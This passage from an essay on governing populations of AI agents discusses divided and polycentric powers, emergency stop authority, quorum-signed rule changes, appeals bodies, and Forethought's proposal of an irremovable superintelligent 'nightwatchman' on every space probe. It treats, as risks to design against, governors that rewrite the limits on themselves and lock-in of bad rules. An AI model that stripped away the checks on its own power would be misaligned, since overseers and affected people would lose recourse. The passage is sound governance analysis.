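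Baronchelli disagrees with Hobbes but borrows his idea that a representative's agreement binds the person who authorised it. If your agent buys something within the limits you set, you are responsible for the purchase. But thousands of such purchases can produce a going price or a standard contract that none of the owners authorised. Owners who consent to each deal haven't thereby consented to the terms that emerge from all of them, so someone needs the authority to hear complaints about those terms.

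Baronchelli thinks a few platforms will probably each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He doesn't expect a single sovereign to appear. He prefers an arrangement like that of financial markets, where different institutions hold different powers. For instance, an exchange can halt trading, a regulator can investigate misconduct, and a court can award damages.

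Both are forms of polycentric governance. Dividing the population between centres lets members move to another centre, while dividing the powers gives members who stay someone to appeal to. Dividing the powers is more useful to outsiders, who can't avoid harms such as smoke from a badly run boiler by switching platforms. The Berkman Klein Center's *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (2026) reports a similar proposal by Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, who want polycentric governance that brings people back into decisions about agents.

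One body doesn't need to hold every power even in an emergency, when the case for a single authority is strongest. Several bodies can each have the power to stop the agents without the others' approval, so that one can act if the rest fail to respond. This also leads to more needless stops, but a short stop usually does little harm. It makes more sense to require the bodies to agree before restarting the agents or changing their rules, because a mistake there can do lasting damage and there is usually time to discuss the decision.

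AgentCity divides powers differently, with agents making the rules, software carrying them out and humans acting as judges. Under any division, the bodies must be able to act against one another. The powers are not really separate if the governor can dismiss the judge or cut off the auditor's access to the records.

### Rules for the people who make the rules

A governor that can rewrite any rule can also remove the limits on itself. *Governing Governance*, a dissertation by Thomas King, distinguishes two kinds of constraint on rule-makers. The first covers what rules they *should* make. A government can pass a surveillance law that violates a human rights charter, but it may face a penalty or a court may annul the law. The second covers how they *can* change the rules. If a government writes down a new law without holding the vote its constitution requires, the law has not changed.

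The second kind resembles regimentation, because it makes the forbidden change ineffective instead of punishing it afterwards. In software, each of the thirty agents on the shared service could have a local controller that accepts a new quota only if at least twenty members have signed it. If the governor tried to cut one agent's quota to zero on its own, the controllers would keep applying the old quota.

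This doesn't protect a minority if 20 members sign a quota of zero for the other ten. The service would also need a constraint of the first kind, such as a guaranteed minimum quota, and a judge who can annul any rule that falls below it. The controllers could enforce this minimum themselves, but many principles are too vague for that, since there is no simple test for whether a quota is "fair", for example.

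King developed formal methods for some of these harder cases. The methods connect concrete rules with abstract principles through statements about what counts as what. For example, storing people's communications might count as interfering with their private life in some circumstances but not others. Software can then check whether a rule complies with a higher-level principle and suggest the smallest changes that would make it comply. People still have to write the statements, and whoever writes them has a lot of influence over the result.

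The rules for changing rules also need protection. If 20 members can vote to lower the required number of signatures to ten, a third of the population can then make every later change. Changing the procedure should therefore require at least as many members as changing an ordinary rule, and preferably more. Ghoroghi similarly wants societies of agents in buildings to have higher-order rules that are hard to change, along with independent checks on what the agents physically do.

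None of this restrains someone who can replace the controllers' software. That power should belong to someone other than the governor, and any replacement should leave a record that others can inspect. Some person or group will always be subject to no higher rule, but dividing the top-level powers at least prevents any one holder from rewriting everything alone.

Agents and owners harmed by a bad decision also need a way to challenge it. Ruan includes a judicial body that hears appeals and records precedents, because without one, wrongly penalised agents have no recourse and similar cases may get different verdicts. Outsiders should have access to this body too. Baronchelli's practical test is whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

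### A governor that nobody can remove

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes an extreme case of a powerful governor. In its scenario, people settle other star systems, and a settlement might destroy its neighbours or create suffering on an enormous scale. News of such an act could take millions of years to reach a distant galaxy, so punishing it afterwards would be useless. Every probe would therefore carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" powerful enough to enforce a few universal rules in the settlement the probe founds. The nightwatchman would also stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of itself.

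The nightwatchmen would let people govern most of their own affairs. But a settlement would have none of the usual protections against a bad governor, because it could not leave, vote its nightwatchman out or overpower it. Identical nightwatchmen would also share flaws. Forethought suggests varying their designs, but admits that more designs would raise the chance that one fails.

Forethought's most serious objection to its own nightwatchman proposal is *lock-in*, the risk that a bad set of rules becomes permanent. Rules that are too broad or too hard to change could block moral and social progress, but someone could get around or rewrite rules that are too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought recommends careful reflection before anyone settles on a final version, and would allow updates from legitimate authorities, such as through a vote by everyone. It leaves open how people would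 decide on prohibitions, and says it would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow set of rules.
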